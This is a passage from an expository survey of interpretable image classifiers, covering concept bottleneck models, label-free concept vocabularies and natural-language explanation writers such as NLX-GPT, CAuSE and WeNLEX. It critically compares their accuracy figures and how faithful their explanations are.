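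Suppose a reader asks whether a serliana would have led the model to classify the example façade as Renaissance. The Renaissance score would rise by 0.14, to 0.20, which is still below the Baroque score of 0.30. The prediction would change only if the serliana also lowered the Baroque score by more than 0.10. Bennetot and colleagues offer counterfactuals of this kind but do not search for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. That search would be easy, because fifteen parts allow only 32,768 different vectors and a program could compute the prediction for each. The results would show which changes in the detected parts alter the prediction, but not how to change the photograph so that the network detects a serliana.

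*Explaining Explanations in AI* also identifies the weakness of this defence, which is that giving people a model as the explanation seems to make things harder than necessary. The template gives readers everything they need to work out that Baroque barely won, except the Renaissance weights, but they have to do the arithmetic themselves.

A restricted vocabulary doesn't necessarily put readers off. Mariotti and colleagues cite a fracture-detection system that describes its findings in a limited vocabulary and sentences of fixed length. Medical readers found these texts more trustworthy than a visual explanation. But this is evidence only about trust, and readers can trust an unfaithful explanation.

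### What better wording could mend

A program could do the arithmetic for the reader and produce a much better sentence from the same numbers:

> The model chose Baroque, but Renaissance came close. It detected a rounded arch, a straight-topped doorway and a porthole, all of which occur in both styles. The arch favored Baroque over Renaissance the most. It detected no broken pediment or twisted column, which would have been clearer signs of Baroque.

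The general statements about the styles come from the experts' graph, and all the rest follows from the weights and the vector. Someone has to decide how small a difference counts as "close", but a few rules would be enough to write such a text, and a language model could vary the phrasing. The program could also give the information in stages during a conversation. Mariotti and colleagues imagine a rejected loan applicant who first learns the predicted risk of default, then which facts raised it above the average, and then what would lower it. Greybox XAI could answer the equivalent questions about a façade.

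The historian's answer, and others like it, contain further information that new wording can't supply:

| Missing from the template sentence | Where the information is | What it would take to add it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rival style and how close it came | Scores of the regression | New wording |
| The main reason | Differences between the weights | New wording |
| Telling parts that the network did not find | Zeros in the vector | New wording |
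| Words suited to the listener | Outside the model | New wording and a glossary |
| Number, size and position of the parts | Roughly, in the segmentation map | A transparent model that receives them |
| Relations between the parts | Partly in the map | A transparent model that uses relations |
| Ornament, sculpture and materials | In the photograph | New annotations and new training |
| Why the network detected a part | Inside the network, in a form nobody can read | A separate method for explaining the network |

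The items in the lower half of the table are hard to add. Bennetot and colleagues propose encoding the size and position of the parts in future versions, but each addition makes the regression harder to follow. It now has 60 weights, one for each combination of fifteen parts and four styles. Recording whether one part stands above another, for every ordered pair of different parts, would add 210 inputs and 840 weights, far too many for a person to hold in mind. There would also be little data to learn these weights from. In the 1,092 photographs that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used, the annotators marked only 62 serlianas and 47 trefoil arches, so many of the pairs would rarely occur.

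The model does not contain the cause behind its weights. A writer who knew some architectural history could add that Baroque architects crowded their doorways with ornament because they wanted drama and awe. The explanation would then sound much more like the historian's. It might even be true of the building, but neither the ornament nor the architects' intentions played any part in the regression's sum.

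## Concept bottlenecks with larger vocabularies

The regression could include ornament if the vocabulary had a name for it and the network could detect it. Greybox XAI has only fifteen names partly because people had to mark every part in the photographs by hand. Most attempts at a larger vocabulary use concept bottleneck models, which first score named concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. Greybox XAI is similar, but its scores can only be 0 or 1.

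### Scoring concepts, then classes

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave these classifiers their name. They call the idea a classic one and cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals this way, before ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. The computation takes the same two steps as in Greybox XAI:

c = g(x)

y = h(c)

Here x is the picture, g a neural network, c its list of concept scores and y the class.

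Koh and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and on knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. For the birds, h was a linear layer, which adds up weighted scores as the regression in Greybox XAI does. For the knees, h was a small neural network, so a reader could see the concept scores but not easily follow how the network turned them into an arthritis grade.

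Since h receives only the scores, a user can correct one and rerun the decision without retraining. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray, they can change that score and h will compute a new grade. In a simulation, replacing the scores for two of the ten knee concepts with radiologists' values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Users can also change scores to answer what-if questions, such as whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had not judged the joint space too narrow. Koh and colleagues stress that the answers describe the model, not the knee. For example, swelling might help to predict arthritis without causing it.

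They trained the two steps in three ways, with these results on the birds:

| Training | What h learns from | Species errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The annotators' concepts | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The scores of a finished g | 24.3% |
| Joint | The scores of g, while both learn together | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% |

Greybox XAI uses independent training. Joint training makes far fewer errors here because it can adjust g's concept scores to improve h's species predictions, but the adjusted scores may no longer quite match the concepts they are named after.

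### Phrases from a language model

All three kinds of training need images with annotated concepts. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the annotators with two existing models, the language model GPT-3 and CLIP. Their method, Label-free CBM, converts a trained network in four steps:

1. GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deletes long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases that CLIP hardly finds in the training images and phrases too similar to a class name. Without this last filter, the model could explain that a picture shows a cat because it shows a cat.
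2. CLIP measures how well every remaining phrase matches every training image.
3. A new linear layer learns to turn the network's feature vector into one score per phrase. Training makes each score rise and fall from image to image as CLIP's does, with extra emphasis on the images that match best. The program drops any phrase whose score doesn't follow CLIP's closely enough.
4. A final linear layer learns to predict the class from the scores. A penalty on its weights leaves only 25 to 35 of them per class different from zero.

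For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, this produced 4,505 concepts. The converted network classified 71.95% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the original. On the bird photographs, it reached 74.31% without using any of the dataset's concept annotations, compared with 76.70% for the original.

Corrections work as before. The ImageNet model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, after giving "a hat" a score of 2.70. When Oikarinen and colleagues set that score to zero, the model predicted "strainer". They also edited the final layer by hand, for instance by making "a green color" count more towards "grasshopper" and less towards "cricket". Five such edits changed ten of the layer's 4.5 million weights, which corrected the predictions for 38 validation images and made 17 others wrong.

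Some errors are hard to fix this way. Oikarinen and colleagues mention snake species that differ only in fine patterns, which are hard to put into words. If a concept score is wrong, the user can overwrite it but, as with Greybox XAI, can't find out why it was wrong.

*Language in a Bottle* (2022) presents LaBo, which also takes its phrases from GPT-3. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) describes how LaBo works. GPT-3 writes sentences about each class, and another language model extracts short phrases from them. LaBo removes class names or replaces them with broader categories, then selects phrases that distinguish the classes and together cover many different properties. It uses CLIP's score for how well an image matches a phrase directly as the concept score. LaBo therefore explains a classifier built on CLIP,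 whereas Label-free CBM can start from any network.

On average over eleven datasets, LaBo was 1.5% more accurate than a linear classifier trained without the phrases. Its lead was clearest when there were few training images, probably because GPT-3 supplied knowledge about the classes that the other classifier had to learn from images. LaBo's performance depends on this knowledge, so a specialised subject may need a specialised language model.

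### Converting a classifier without CLIP

Label-free CBM explains a network with concept scores that imitate CLIP's. Sammani and colleagues object that this interprets the network through CLIP's measure of similarity instead of the network's own, and may introduce CLIP's biases. Their alternative, U-F²-CBM, uses neither CLIP nor concept labels, and they applied it to 40 trained classifiers.

The main step aligns the classifier with a text encoder, a model trained only on text that turns a sentence into a vector. The sentence "an image of a goldfish" becomes a vector of 384 numbers, which has nothing in common with the classifier's feature vector f. A small network therefore learns to translate f into a new vector f̃, also of 384 numbers. Comparing f̃ with the sentence vector uᵢ of each class gives a new class score sᵢ = f̃ · uᵢ, and softmax turns the new scores into probabilities pᵢ. Training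 adjusts only the small network, to minimise

L = −Σ oᵢ log pᵢ,

where oᵢ is the probability that the original classifier gave to class i. If the original gave a photograph 90% for goldfish and 8% for tench, f̃ has to end up close to the goldfish sentence and somewhat less close to the tench sentence. The original classifier's answers are the only target, mistakes included, so the images need no labels. The aligned classifiers lost about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on average.

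Any word can now receive a score, because the text encoder can turn it into a vector and compare it with f̃. Sammani and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words, minus class names, their synonyms, their broader categories and related species. The weight between a word and a class is simply the similarity of their two text vectors, so this step needs no training either. With the word vectors in a table C and the class sentences in a table U, the class scores are

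(f̃ · Cᵀ) · (C · Uᵀ).

The first bracket contains the concept scores and the second the weights. Sammani and colleagues compared the result on ImageNet with earlier bottlenecks, including two later CLIP-based models called CDM and DN-CBM. All used the same concept set:

| Model | With a ResNet-50 | With a ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | 78.9% |
| CDM | 72.2% | 79.3% |
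| DN-CBM | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| U-F²-CBM | 73.9% | 79.3% |

With the ViT-B/16, U-F²-CBM scores 0.2 points below DN-CBM, although Sammani and colleagues write that their model outperforms all the others. Its best result, 86.4%, comes from a much stronger network that reaches 87.5% by itself. The models in the table also differ in their networks as well as their bottlenecks. The four earlier models use CLIP's versions of the two networks, whereas U-F²-CBM uses versions trained to classify ImageNet.

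The ordinary ResNet-50 allows a fairer comparison because both teams converted it. It scores 76.13% unconverted. The converted model scored 71.95% with Label-free CBM, according to that method's own paper, and 73.9% with U-F²-CBM. But Label-free CBM uses at most about 35 concepts for a class, while U-F²-CBM gives nearly every word in its vocabulary some weight for every class, so a list of its top ten words leaves out thousands of small contributions.

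Because the weights come from text alone, they also contain associations unrelated to pictures. For the bird called a drake, the model lists "Rihanna" and "lyric", since the text encoder associates "Drake" mainly with the musician. For the African grey, a parrot, it lists "Ethiopian" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues reply that such words make up only about 0.01% of the score, that correct ones such as "duck" also appear, and that CLIP-based bottlenecks have the same problem.

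### Correcting a black box through a bottleneck

The methods so far replace the original last layer with a bottleneck. In *Intervening in Black Box* (2025), Xiong, Dong and colleagues instead use a temporary bottleneck to find what a black box gets wrong, correct the bottleneck, and train the black box to imitate it. They call the method CBM-HNMU.

It starts with the classes that the black box confuses most often. A separate technique extracts the image patches that matter to one of the network's hidden layers, and CLIP scores the patches against phrases written by ChatGPT. A linear layer then learns to predict the black box's outputs for the confused classes from these scores. The program zeroes the weights of phrases that lowered the score of the correct class or raised the score of a wrong one. Finally, the black box trains on the corrected outputs for the confused classes and on its old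 outputs for all the others.

Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average for each network. The largest gain, from 80.92% to 83.56%, was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects and animals. As a control, Xiong and colleagues also removed randomly chosen phrases. One network's accuracy on flowers rose from 94.28% to 95.36% when they removed the selected phrases, and to 94.72% when they removed random ones. Across the six combinations of network and dataset they compared, removing random phrases achieved between 8% and 75% of the full gain. Choosing the right phrases therefore helps, but part of the improvement comes from the extra round of training.

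One of their examples also shows how loosely a phrase can fit. The network had misclassified a sword lily as a bougainvillea, and the program removed "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", which it treated as a feature of both. A spadix is the fleshy spike of plants such as the arum lily, and neither sword lilies nor bougainvilleas have one. The phrase probably stood for something else in the middle of the flower. Thirty non-expert volunteers judged the removed phrases to be plausible sources of confusion, but their judgement can't show what the network had detected.

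### Scores that carry more than their names

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score contains information about the class beyond what the concept's name describes. Suppose the façade classifier scores "pointed arch" at 0.9 for Gothic churches and at 0.8 for the few Renaissance buildings that have one. Both scores correctly indicate a pointed arch, but the last layer can use the 0.1 difference to separate the styles. The explanation would then give the pointed arch as the reason, although the buildings in both groups have one.

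Correcting a model's concept scores can reveal leakage. Koh and colleagues jointly trained a knee model with much more emphasis on the grade than on the concepts. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, its errors slightly increased. The true values should have helped if the scores had contained only information about the named concepts, so the model must have relied on something else in them. The jointly trained bird model, the most accurate of the bottlenecks, did not benefit from corrections either. They suspect that this was partly due to their makeshift way of turning "yes" and "no" into raw scores. A version that passed on probabilities instead responded better to corrections, but had an error rate of 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the original.

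*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used separate interpretation methods to trace the concept scores back to the image, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird annotations could encourage this. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having them. A network that recognises a crow by its beak can then score "black wings" correctly even when the photograph doesn't show the wings.

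U-F²-CBM seems particularly likely to give high scores to concepts that are typical of a class but absent from the image, because its alignment step learns only from class probabilities. That step moves the embedding of a goldfish photograph towards the goldfish sentence, which lies near words such as "orange" and "fins" in the text encoder's space. A white goldfish might therefore still score highly for "orange". Recolouring the fish and rerunning the model would test this.

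Sammani and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect the decision. They built a bottleneck for ten classes from fifty concepts, five per class. Setting the five concepts of each image's true class to zero lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.8% to 76.0%. This shows that the concepts matter to the calculation, but not that they describe the picture. "Orange" would matter just as much if its score came from the class rather than the picture. The top concepts also largely agree with those CLIP finds in the same images (about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1), which is better evidence that they describe the picture. But CLIP, too, could favour words typical of a class over words that fit the particular photograph.

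### Random words

High accuracy may not mean that the phrases are good. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), which introduced WaffleCLIP, Roth and colleagues started from a method that adds descriptions written by GPT-3 to a class name, for example "a waffle, which has a round shape", and averages CLIP's match between the picture and several such sentences. When they replaced the descriptions with random words or strings of characters, the classifier performed about as well, so the meaning of the descriptions accounted for little of the accuracy.

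The result does not transfer directly to bottlenecks, because every WaffleCLIP sentence still contains the class name, which can account for most of the accuracy. By contrast, Label-free CBM, LaBo and U-F²-CBM all filter class names out.

The formula for U-F²-CBM nevertheless leads to a similar conclusion. Without the brackets, the class scores are f̃ · CᵀC · Uᵀ. Sammani and colleagues point out that if CᵀC is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, the result is the aligned classifier without any concepts. If the 20,000 words were replaced by 20,000 random directions in the space of 384 numbers, CᵀC would be close to the identity multiplied by 20,000/384, or about 52. Every class score would then be about 52 times larger, but the highest-scoring class would rarely change. Random directions could therefore match the accuracy of the aligned classifier, so the 79.3% is not evidence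 that the words fit.

This may also help explain why, with the ViT-B/16, the common English words reached 79.3% but a set of phrases written by a language model reached only 76.4%. Sammani and colleagues attribute the gap to false associations in the phrases. The common words may also be spread more evenly through the text space, which would bring CᵀC closer to a multiple of the identity.

### Narrowing the bottleneck

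Independent training offers some protection against leakage, since h learns from the annotators' yes-or-no values and so cannot learn to use small differences between scores. In Koh and colleagues' knee experiment, the independently trained model was the most accurate once all ten concepts had been corrected. But independent training was less accurate than joint training on the birds, and it requires annotations, which the larger vocabularies were meant to avoid.

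Limiting the number of concepts used for each class takes less work. Label-free CBM's 4,505 scores are weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50's feature vector, so they could preserve everything in it. The next step restricts the model by giving each class only 25 to 35 weights. With so few, noise is less likely to work as well as meaningful phrases, and the reader can see the whole sum. Oikarinen and colleagues found that removing this restriction makes the model more accurate but harder to interpret.

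Other researchers tie concepts to places in the image. VLG-CBM (2024), by Srivastava, Yan and Weng, takes its concept labels from a grounding model, which locates the object or part that a phrase refers to. Benou and Riklin-Raviv (2025) build what they call spatially aware bottlenecks. Readers can check a concept's location, and a "pointed arch" located in the sky is obviously wrong. Like saliency maps, locations help less with properties that share a region.

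### What the reader sees

Label-free CBM explains a decision with a bar chart. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the longest bar is labeled "a red head" and another is labeled "NOT a rosy breast". A birdwatcher might use these phrases, and the model has far more of them to draw on than fifteen part names. In a large crowdsourced evaluation, people found the model more interpretable than a standard network by two measures. Such a vocabulary could include "ornament crowded around the door", which Greybox XAI cannot express.

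Each phrase remains a separate item with its own number. The chart doesn't connect the red head with the missing rosy breast, or indicate that the bird might have been another species. The lists are also repetitive and mix visible with invisible properties. U-F²-CBM's reasons for "scorpion" include both claws on the legs and large claws like a crab's, along with being venomous, which a photograph can't show.

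The lists can still be revealing. For a photograph of a dumbbell, the top concept was "lift arm on the side", because most dumbbells in the training images have an arm lifting them. The model supplied only the phrases and their weights, and Sammani and colleagues wrote the clear, ordinary sentences that explain this result.

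## Explanation writers trained on human sentences

Someone still has to turn a bar chart of phrases into a sentence. Since 2016, researchers have also trained neural networks to write the sentence. In the standard design, a classifier predicts the class, and a second network, the writer, produces a sentence giving the reason. The writer learns from sentences that people wrote about similar pictures, so its text reads much more naturally than a template. Whether the text also explains the classifier's decision depends on what input the writer receives and what its training rewards.

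### A writer for bird photographs

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built what they believed to be the first such system for deep image classifiers. They used 11,788 photographs of the same 200 bird species as Koh and colleagues, with five human sentences for each photograph. The system works in four steps:

1. A trained classifier, with an accuracy of 84%, turns the photograph into a feature vector of 8,192 numbers and predicts the species.
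2. The writer receives this vector, a second vector that represents the predicted species, and the words it has produced so far.
3. It gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, draws the next word and repeats this until the sentence ends.
4. The program puts the species name and "because" in front of the sentence.

Hendricks and colleagues stress that the people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds, not explaining why a bird belonged to a species. The word "because" in the generated explanations therefore still comes from a template.

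But they wanted each explanation to name features that are visible in the photograph and also set the species apart, such as a western grebe's red eye. A description like "a large bird with a white neck and black back" is correct for the grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species may mention features that the photograph doesn't show.

### Rewarding sentences that give away the species

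Ordinary training teaches the writer to give a high probability to each next word of a human sentence. This favours safe sentences such as "This is a white bird with grey wings", which fit many species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to guess the species from a sentence alone. During training, the writer produces trial sentences, and the reward for each is the probability that this sentence classifier gives to the correct species. Written as a quantity to minimise, the goal is

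−Σ log p(next word | earlier words, picture, species) − λ · E[p(species | trial sentence)].

The sum runs over the words of the human sentence, E stands for the average over trial sentences, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

The reward has to apply to the whole sentence because "black" and "red eye" each fit several species, while an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird. Sampling a word is an all-or-nothing step, like the zeros and ones in Greybox XAI, so no gradient can pass back through it. The researchers got around this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes all the words of a trial sentence more probable in proportion to the sentence's reward.

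The experiments compared the full model with four reduced versions:

| Version | Uses the picture | Uses the species | Trained with the reward | Rank of the correct species (of 200) | Bird-watchers' mean rank (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | No | Yes | No | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Description | Yes | No | No | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| With species | Yes | Yes | No | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| With reward | Yes | No | Yes | 19.8 | 3.22 |
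| Full model | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13.1 | 2.78 |

Lower is better in both columns of ranks. The first measures how closely a sentence resembles the human sentences for its own species, compared with those for the other 199. The full model clearly does best here. The second comes from two experienced bird-watchers, who ranked the five versions' sentences for 91 photographs by how well they explained the species. Random rankings would average 3, so 2.78 is a small lead. The runner-up was the definition model, which never uses the photograph and produces the same sentence for every bird of a species. (The paper's text gives second place to the description model, but its table puts that model fourth.)

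Neither column measures faithfulness, because the bird-watchers could judge the bird but not how the classifier reached its output. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish "introspection", which explains how a model reached its output, from "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits the output, and they chose justification as more useful to non-experts. Justification suits an app that teaches people to recognise grebes, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know why the classifier confuses grebes with albatrosses.

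### When the label supplies the evidence

The vector that represents each species is the average of a language model's internal states over that species' training sentences, so it roughly summarises what people usually say about the bird. To see how much the writer relied on this vector, Hendricks and colleagues gave the writer a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting". The writer produced "this is a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", with colours that were not in the photograph.

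So if a classifier made this mistake, the writer would invent evidence for it. The photograph does have some influence. When the writer was given the same wrong label for an orange Baltimore oriole, its explanation mentioned red and yellow, which are close to orange.

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) addresses the invented colours with a critic, a model trained only to judge whether a phrase describes something in a picture. A rule-based program splits the sentence into phrases such as "red belly", and the critic checks each one. The critic should catch the swallow's red belly, but it would not catch a visible feature that played no part in the decision, such as the arches in the grey-sky example.

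### Answer and explanation in one text

Later researchers extended the design to other tasks. Park and colleagues (2018) provided explanations for answers to questions about pictures (VQA-X, 33,000 samples) and for activity recognition (ACT-X, 18,000 samples). Kayser and colleagues (2021) built e-ViL, a benchmark for explanation writers. Its tasks include e-SNLI-VE, in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither (430,000 samples).

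NLX-GPT, which Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis introduced in 2022, merges the answering and explaining networks into one. A small language model receives a question and the picture, encoded by CLIP's image encoder, and continues the text with "the answer is", the answer, "because" and an explanation. It learns to produce both the answer and the explanation through a single training objective, predicting the next word.

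A fused model uses the same parameters for the answer and the explanation, but it produces the answer first. It can then pick the words that usually follow such an answer, whatever led to it. The argument for merging the classifier and the explanation writer is that both outputs then come from the same reasoning process, but shared parameters don't guarantee this.

NLX-GPT also explains only its own answers, so the owner of a trained ResNet-50 would learn nothing about that network from it. In the later paper *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis used CLIPScore to rate sentences from four versions of such merged models as explanations for several classifiers. Each version's score was identical across five of these classifiers. NLX-GPT scored 28.53 on all five, apparently because its sentences were the same whichever classifier was being explained.

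### ImageNetX, or explanations from class names

*Uni-NLX* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2023) trained one model of this kind on seven datasets with about a million samples in total. One of the datasets, ImageNetX, was new and covered ordinary image classification. Each of its 144,000 samples pairs an ImageNet photograph with an explanation of its class, and the question is always "What category is this?"

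ChatGPT wrote these explanations, not people. The researchers gave it the name of each of the 1,000 classes and asked 50 times per class for the physical features in at most 50 words. They attached each training description to three photographs of the class. Since ChatGPT never saw the photographs, only a photograph's class helps to predict its text. A writer trained on this data can at best learn to reproduce ChatGPT's descriptions of the class, much like the definition model for birds but in better prose.

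For a photograph of a bald eagle, the model mentions the white head and hooked yellow beak. It also recites a wingspan of up to 7 feet and a weight of up to 14 pounds, although a classifier cannot determine an eagle's weight from a photograph.

According to a footnote in the paper, "explanations" means additional information about the answer, not an account of how the model decided. The main text is less accurate, because it presents a robin's red breast and greyish-brown back as concepts that influenced the prediction.

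Sammani and Deligiannis also tested whether texts in this style help CLIP classify pictures. A writer trained on ImageNetX produced the texts from the class names. Adding them to the names raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 64.9% to 66.6%, but the gain depended on the wording around the texts and on averaging four texts per class. Attaching one text to the plain prompt "a photo of a…" lowered accuracy to 63.8%. Even the better result shows only that the texts describe the classes well, and it is not evidence of what led the writer's own model to an answer.

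### Sentences that repeat the question

The other new dataset, VQA-ParaX, consists of questions, answers and explanations that ChatGPT wrote from long image captions. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for "an explanation", it mostly replied that the answer was stated in the text. They then asked for "more information about the answer" and told it not to restate the question and answer as an explanation.

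The trained model learned to do this anyway. When asked what is on the table, it answers "cake" and explains that "there is cake on the table". When asked what is on top of the plate, it answers "pizza" and explains that there is pizza on top of a plate. Sammani and Deligiannis found this shortcut in VQA-ParaX and in A-OKVQA, an older question-answering dataset. Models trained on a single task had the same fault, so merging the seven tasks did not cause it.

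As further evidence, they compared heat maps of the model's attention for different questions about the same picture and found no difference. They concluded that the model does not reason about its answers. The maps are fairly weak evidence, because two questions may concern the same part of a picture. The sentences are stronger evidence, because anyone who knows the question and the answer could write them without seeing the picture.

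The paper does not report this shortcut for ImageNetX, where the fixed question leaves little to repeat. The equivalent there would be to recite the class description, which readers would be less likely to notice because it sounds informative.

### Learning what annotators would say

The cake sentence is an extreme case of a general problem. Training compares the writer's sentence with an annotator's sentence, but never with what the classifier did. The façade classifier relies on grey skies, but a writer trained on art historians' sentences would learn to mention arches. Sentences from better historians would make its explanations more convincing, but no more accurate about the classifier.

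Sammani and Deligiannis make this objection to all writers trained on annotated explanations. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, add that human sentences can't cover a classifier's mistakes. Engineers most need to understand these mistakes, but a radiologist has no reason to write down why a healthy lung shows pneumonia. Since every classifier makes different mistakes, a complete training set would need explanations for all the right and wrong predictions of each one.

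The bird model's writer receives the classifier's feature vector, so it has access to what the classifier detected, but not to what determined the classification. In the façade example, the third number didn't affect the choice of style. If that number happened to track bell towers, the writer could still turn it into "because it has a bell tower".

### Swapping internal states

Two recent methods add the missing comparison with the classifier. The first, *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), builds on work on causal abstraction by Geiger and colleagues (2021).

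Training a second model to give the same answers as the classifier is not enough, because the two can rely on different features. Suppose every Gothic church in the photographs has both pointed arches and a grey sky, and no other building has either. If the façade classifier decides by the sky and its copy decides by the arches, they will always agree on these photographs.

An interchange intervention can tell them apart. It runs one picture (the base) through a network and saves one of the internal values. It then runs another picture (the source) but replaces that value with the saved one. Suppose both models have one internal value for pointed arches and one for a grey sky:

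| Run | Arches | Grey sky | Classifier (uses the sky) | Copy (uses the arches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: Gothic church on a dull day | 1 | 1 | Gothic | Gothic |
| Source: Baroque church in sunshine | 0 | 0 | Baroque | Baroque |
| Source with the base's sky value | 0 | 1 | Gothic | Baroque |

The swap changes the classifier's answer but not the copy's. Training the copy to match the classifier after such swaps would push it to use the sky too. One model is a causal abstraction of another if its variables correspond to parts of the other model and changing a variable and its counterpart together always has the same effect on both outputs.

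### CAuSE

CAuSE explains classifiers that take a picture together with a text, such as a meme with its caption or a photograph with a question. The classifier itself stays frozen. Its encoder turns the input into a vector c, and its last layers, the head, turn c into a class. The explainer then works as follows:

1. A small network translates c into the first input of GPT-2, a language model that writes the explanation.
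2. An aggregator adds up the scores that GPT-2 gave to every word in its vocabulary, over all positions in the sentence, and converts the totals into a vector as long as c.
3. A copy of the classifier's head predicts the class from that vector.

Training has four goals: the text should resemble a human explanation, the copied head should give the same class probabilities as the original, its weights should stay close to the original's, and the two heads should still agree after interchange interventions. These interventions swap a random 20% of the neurons in both heads at each step. Training uses human explanations only for inputs that the classifier got right. When the classifier was wrong, the explainer learns only to match its prediction.

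The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), measures the disagreement between the heads, where p is the original's probability for a class and q is the copy's. It is zero if all the probabilities match, and training is meant to reduce it. In the paper's toy example, the original head gives 56%, 24% and 20% to three classes after a swap, and the copy gives 36%, 33% and 31%. The divergence is 0.036 with base-10 logarithms.

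Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested CAuSE on three tasks (Hateful Memes, e-SNLI-VE and VQA-X) with four classifiers. They altered each vector c until the classifier's answer changed, then checked whether the explainer's class changed accordingly. The final score is the harmonic mean of this agreement and the share of outputs that named any class. In ten of the twelve combinations of task and classifier, CAuSE scored higher than both a plain writer and one that also learned to imitate the classifier's answers, but without the swaps.

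For a CLIP-based meme classifier, the score rose from 18.2 with the plain writer to 52.7 with CAuSE, but all of this gain came from a rise in the share of usable outputs, from 10.2% to 50.1%. Agreement among the usable outputs fell from 83.0 to 55.4, not far above guessing on a two-class task.

These scores also compare class labels instead of reasons. For the statement "A juggler is performing outdoors", CAuSE correctly reported one classifier's verdict that the statement follows from the picture, but the reason it gave described a man jumping over a hurdle. A score based on labels counts this explanation as faithful. LLaVA, a vision–language model fine-tuned to imitate the classifier, reached 94.1 on label agreement for VQA-X, while CAuSE scored between 61.2 and 87.8 depending on the classifier. LLaVA had no access to the classifier's internal states, so a high score evidently doesn't require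 information about how the classifier reached its label.

One evaluation did consider the classifier's reasons. A multimodal language model ranked the competing explanations by how well they fitted the VisualBERT classifier's prediction and its LIME saliency maps. On a scale from 0 to 2, CAuSE averaged 1.15 on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 0.96 for the plain writer, and led by 0.10 and 0.14 on the other two tasks. This is modest support for CAuSE, and it depends on how reliable the maps and the language model's rankings are.

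In one example, a classifier was shown a photograph and asked "Is a storm going on?" It answered yes, and CAuSE explained "yes because it is black and white". No annotator would have given this reason, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that it exposes a shortcut. They may be right, but they didn't test this directly by running the classifier on a colour version of the photograph. Two annotators rated the explanation highly for how well it justified the prediction, but they couldn't see the classifier's internals.

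CAuSE's text is also less fluent than the plain writer's. Across 150 explanations, these annotators rated CAuSE 2.79 out of 5 for fluency and the plain writer 3.09, but they rated CAuSE higher for relatedness to the prediction, at 2.49 to 2.29. When the classifier was only 52% sure that a picture contradicted "Dog chasing a squirrel", CAuSE produced an incoherent sentence containing the word "either". The researchers interpret this as a sign of the classifier's doubt, though a reader would probably notice only that the sentence is incoherent.

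### WeNLEX

WeNLEX checks an explanation by turning it back into a picture. If a text contains what the classifier used, a picture made from that text should affect the classifier the same way the original picture did. Rio-Torto and colleagues applied this to a DenseNet-121 that labels ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays as positive, uncertain or negative.

For each diagnosis that the classifier predicts, the writer receives the image features, all the predictions and the name of the diagnosis. It produces a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a decoder can later turn into words. Another network turns the embedding into a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, and the classifier processes that image. Training then applies two tests of faithfulness:

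- The features of the generated images, averaged over all the explanations for one X-ray, should match the features of the original.
- Each generated image should lead the classifier to the same prediction for the diagnosis in question, even if that prediction was wrong.

To make the text sound like a radiologist, the method needs only five clinicians' sentences per diagnosis. None of them has to belong to the X-ray at hand. Training compares the generated embeddings x with the clinicians' embeddings y as groups, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

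MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y).

Here k is close to 1 for two similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. If the groups have the same distribution, the similarities within and between them cancel and the result is zero.

The researchers compared several versions with an earlier writer of their own that had learned from a human explanation for every training example:

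| Version | Evidence matches the classifier's (F1, out of 100) | Decisions changed by covering the region described | Diagnosis recoverable from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, fully supervised writer | 10.4 | 97.6% | 90.0% |
| Clinicians' sentences only | 7.6 | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| Plus matching features | 9.3 | 92.5% | 77.8% |
| Plus matching features and prediction | 9.4 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
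| The same, trained together with the classifier | 10.6 | 95.7% | 91.2% |

For the second column, the vision–language model CheXagent located the finding in the X-ray, and the program covered that region and reran the classifier. CheXagent also took the place of the human reader in the last column.

With a frozen classifier, the complete method scored below the fully supervised writer on both faithfulness measures in the table. It also scored lower on a third, how much covering the region changed the classifier's raw scores (0.33 against 0.57). The comparison is imperfect because the supervised writer had a different classifier, trained along with it, which may simply react more strongly to covered regions.

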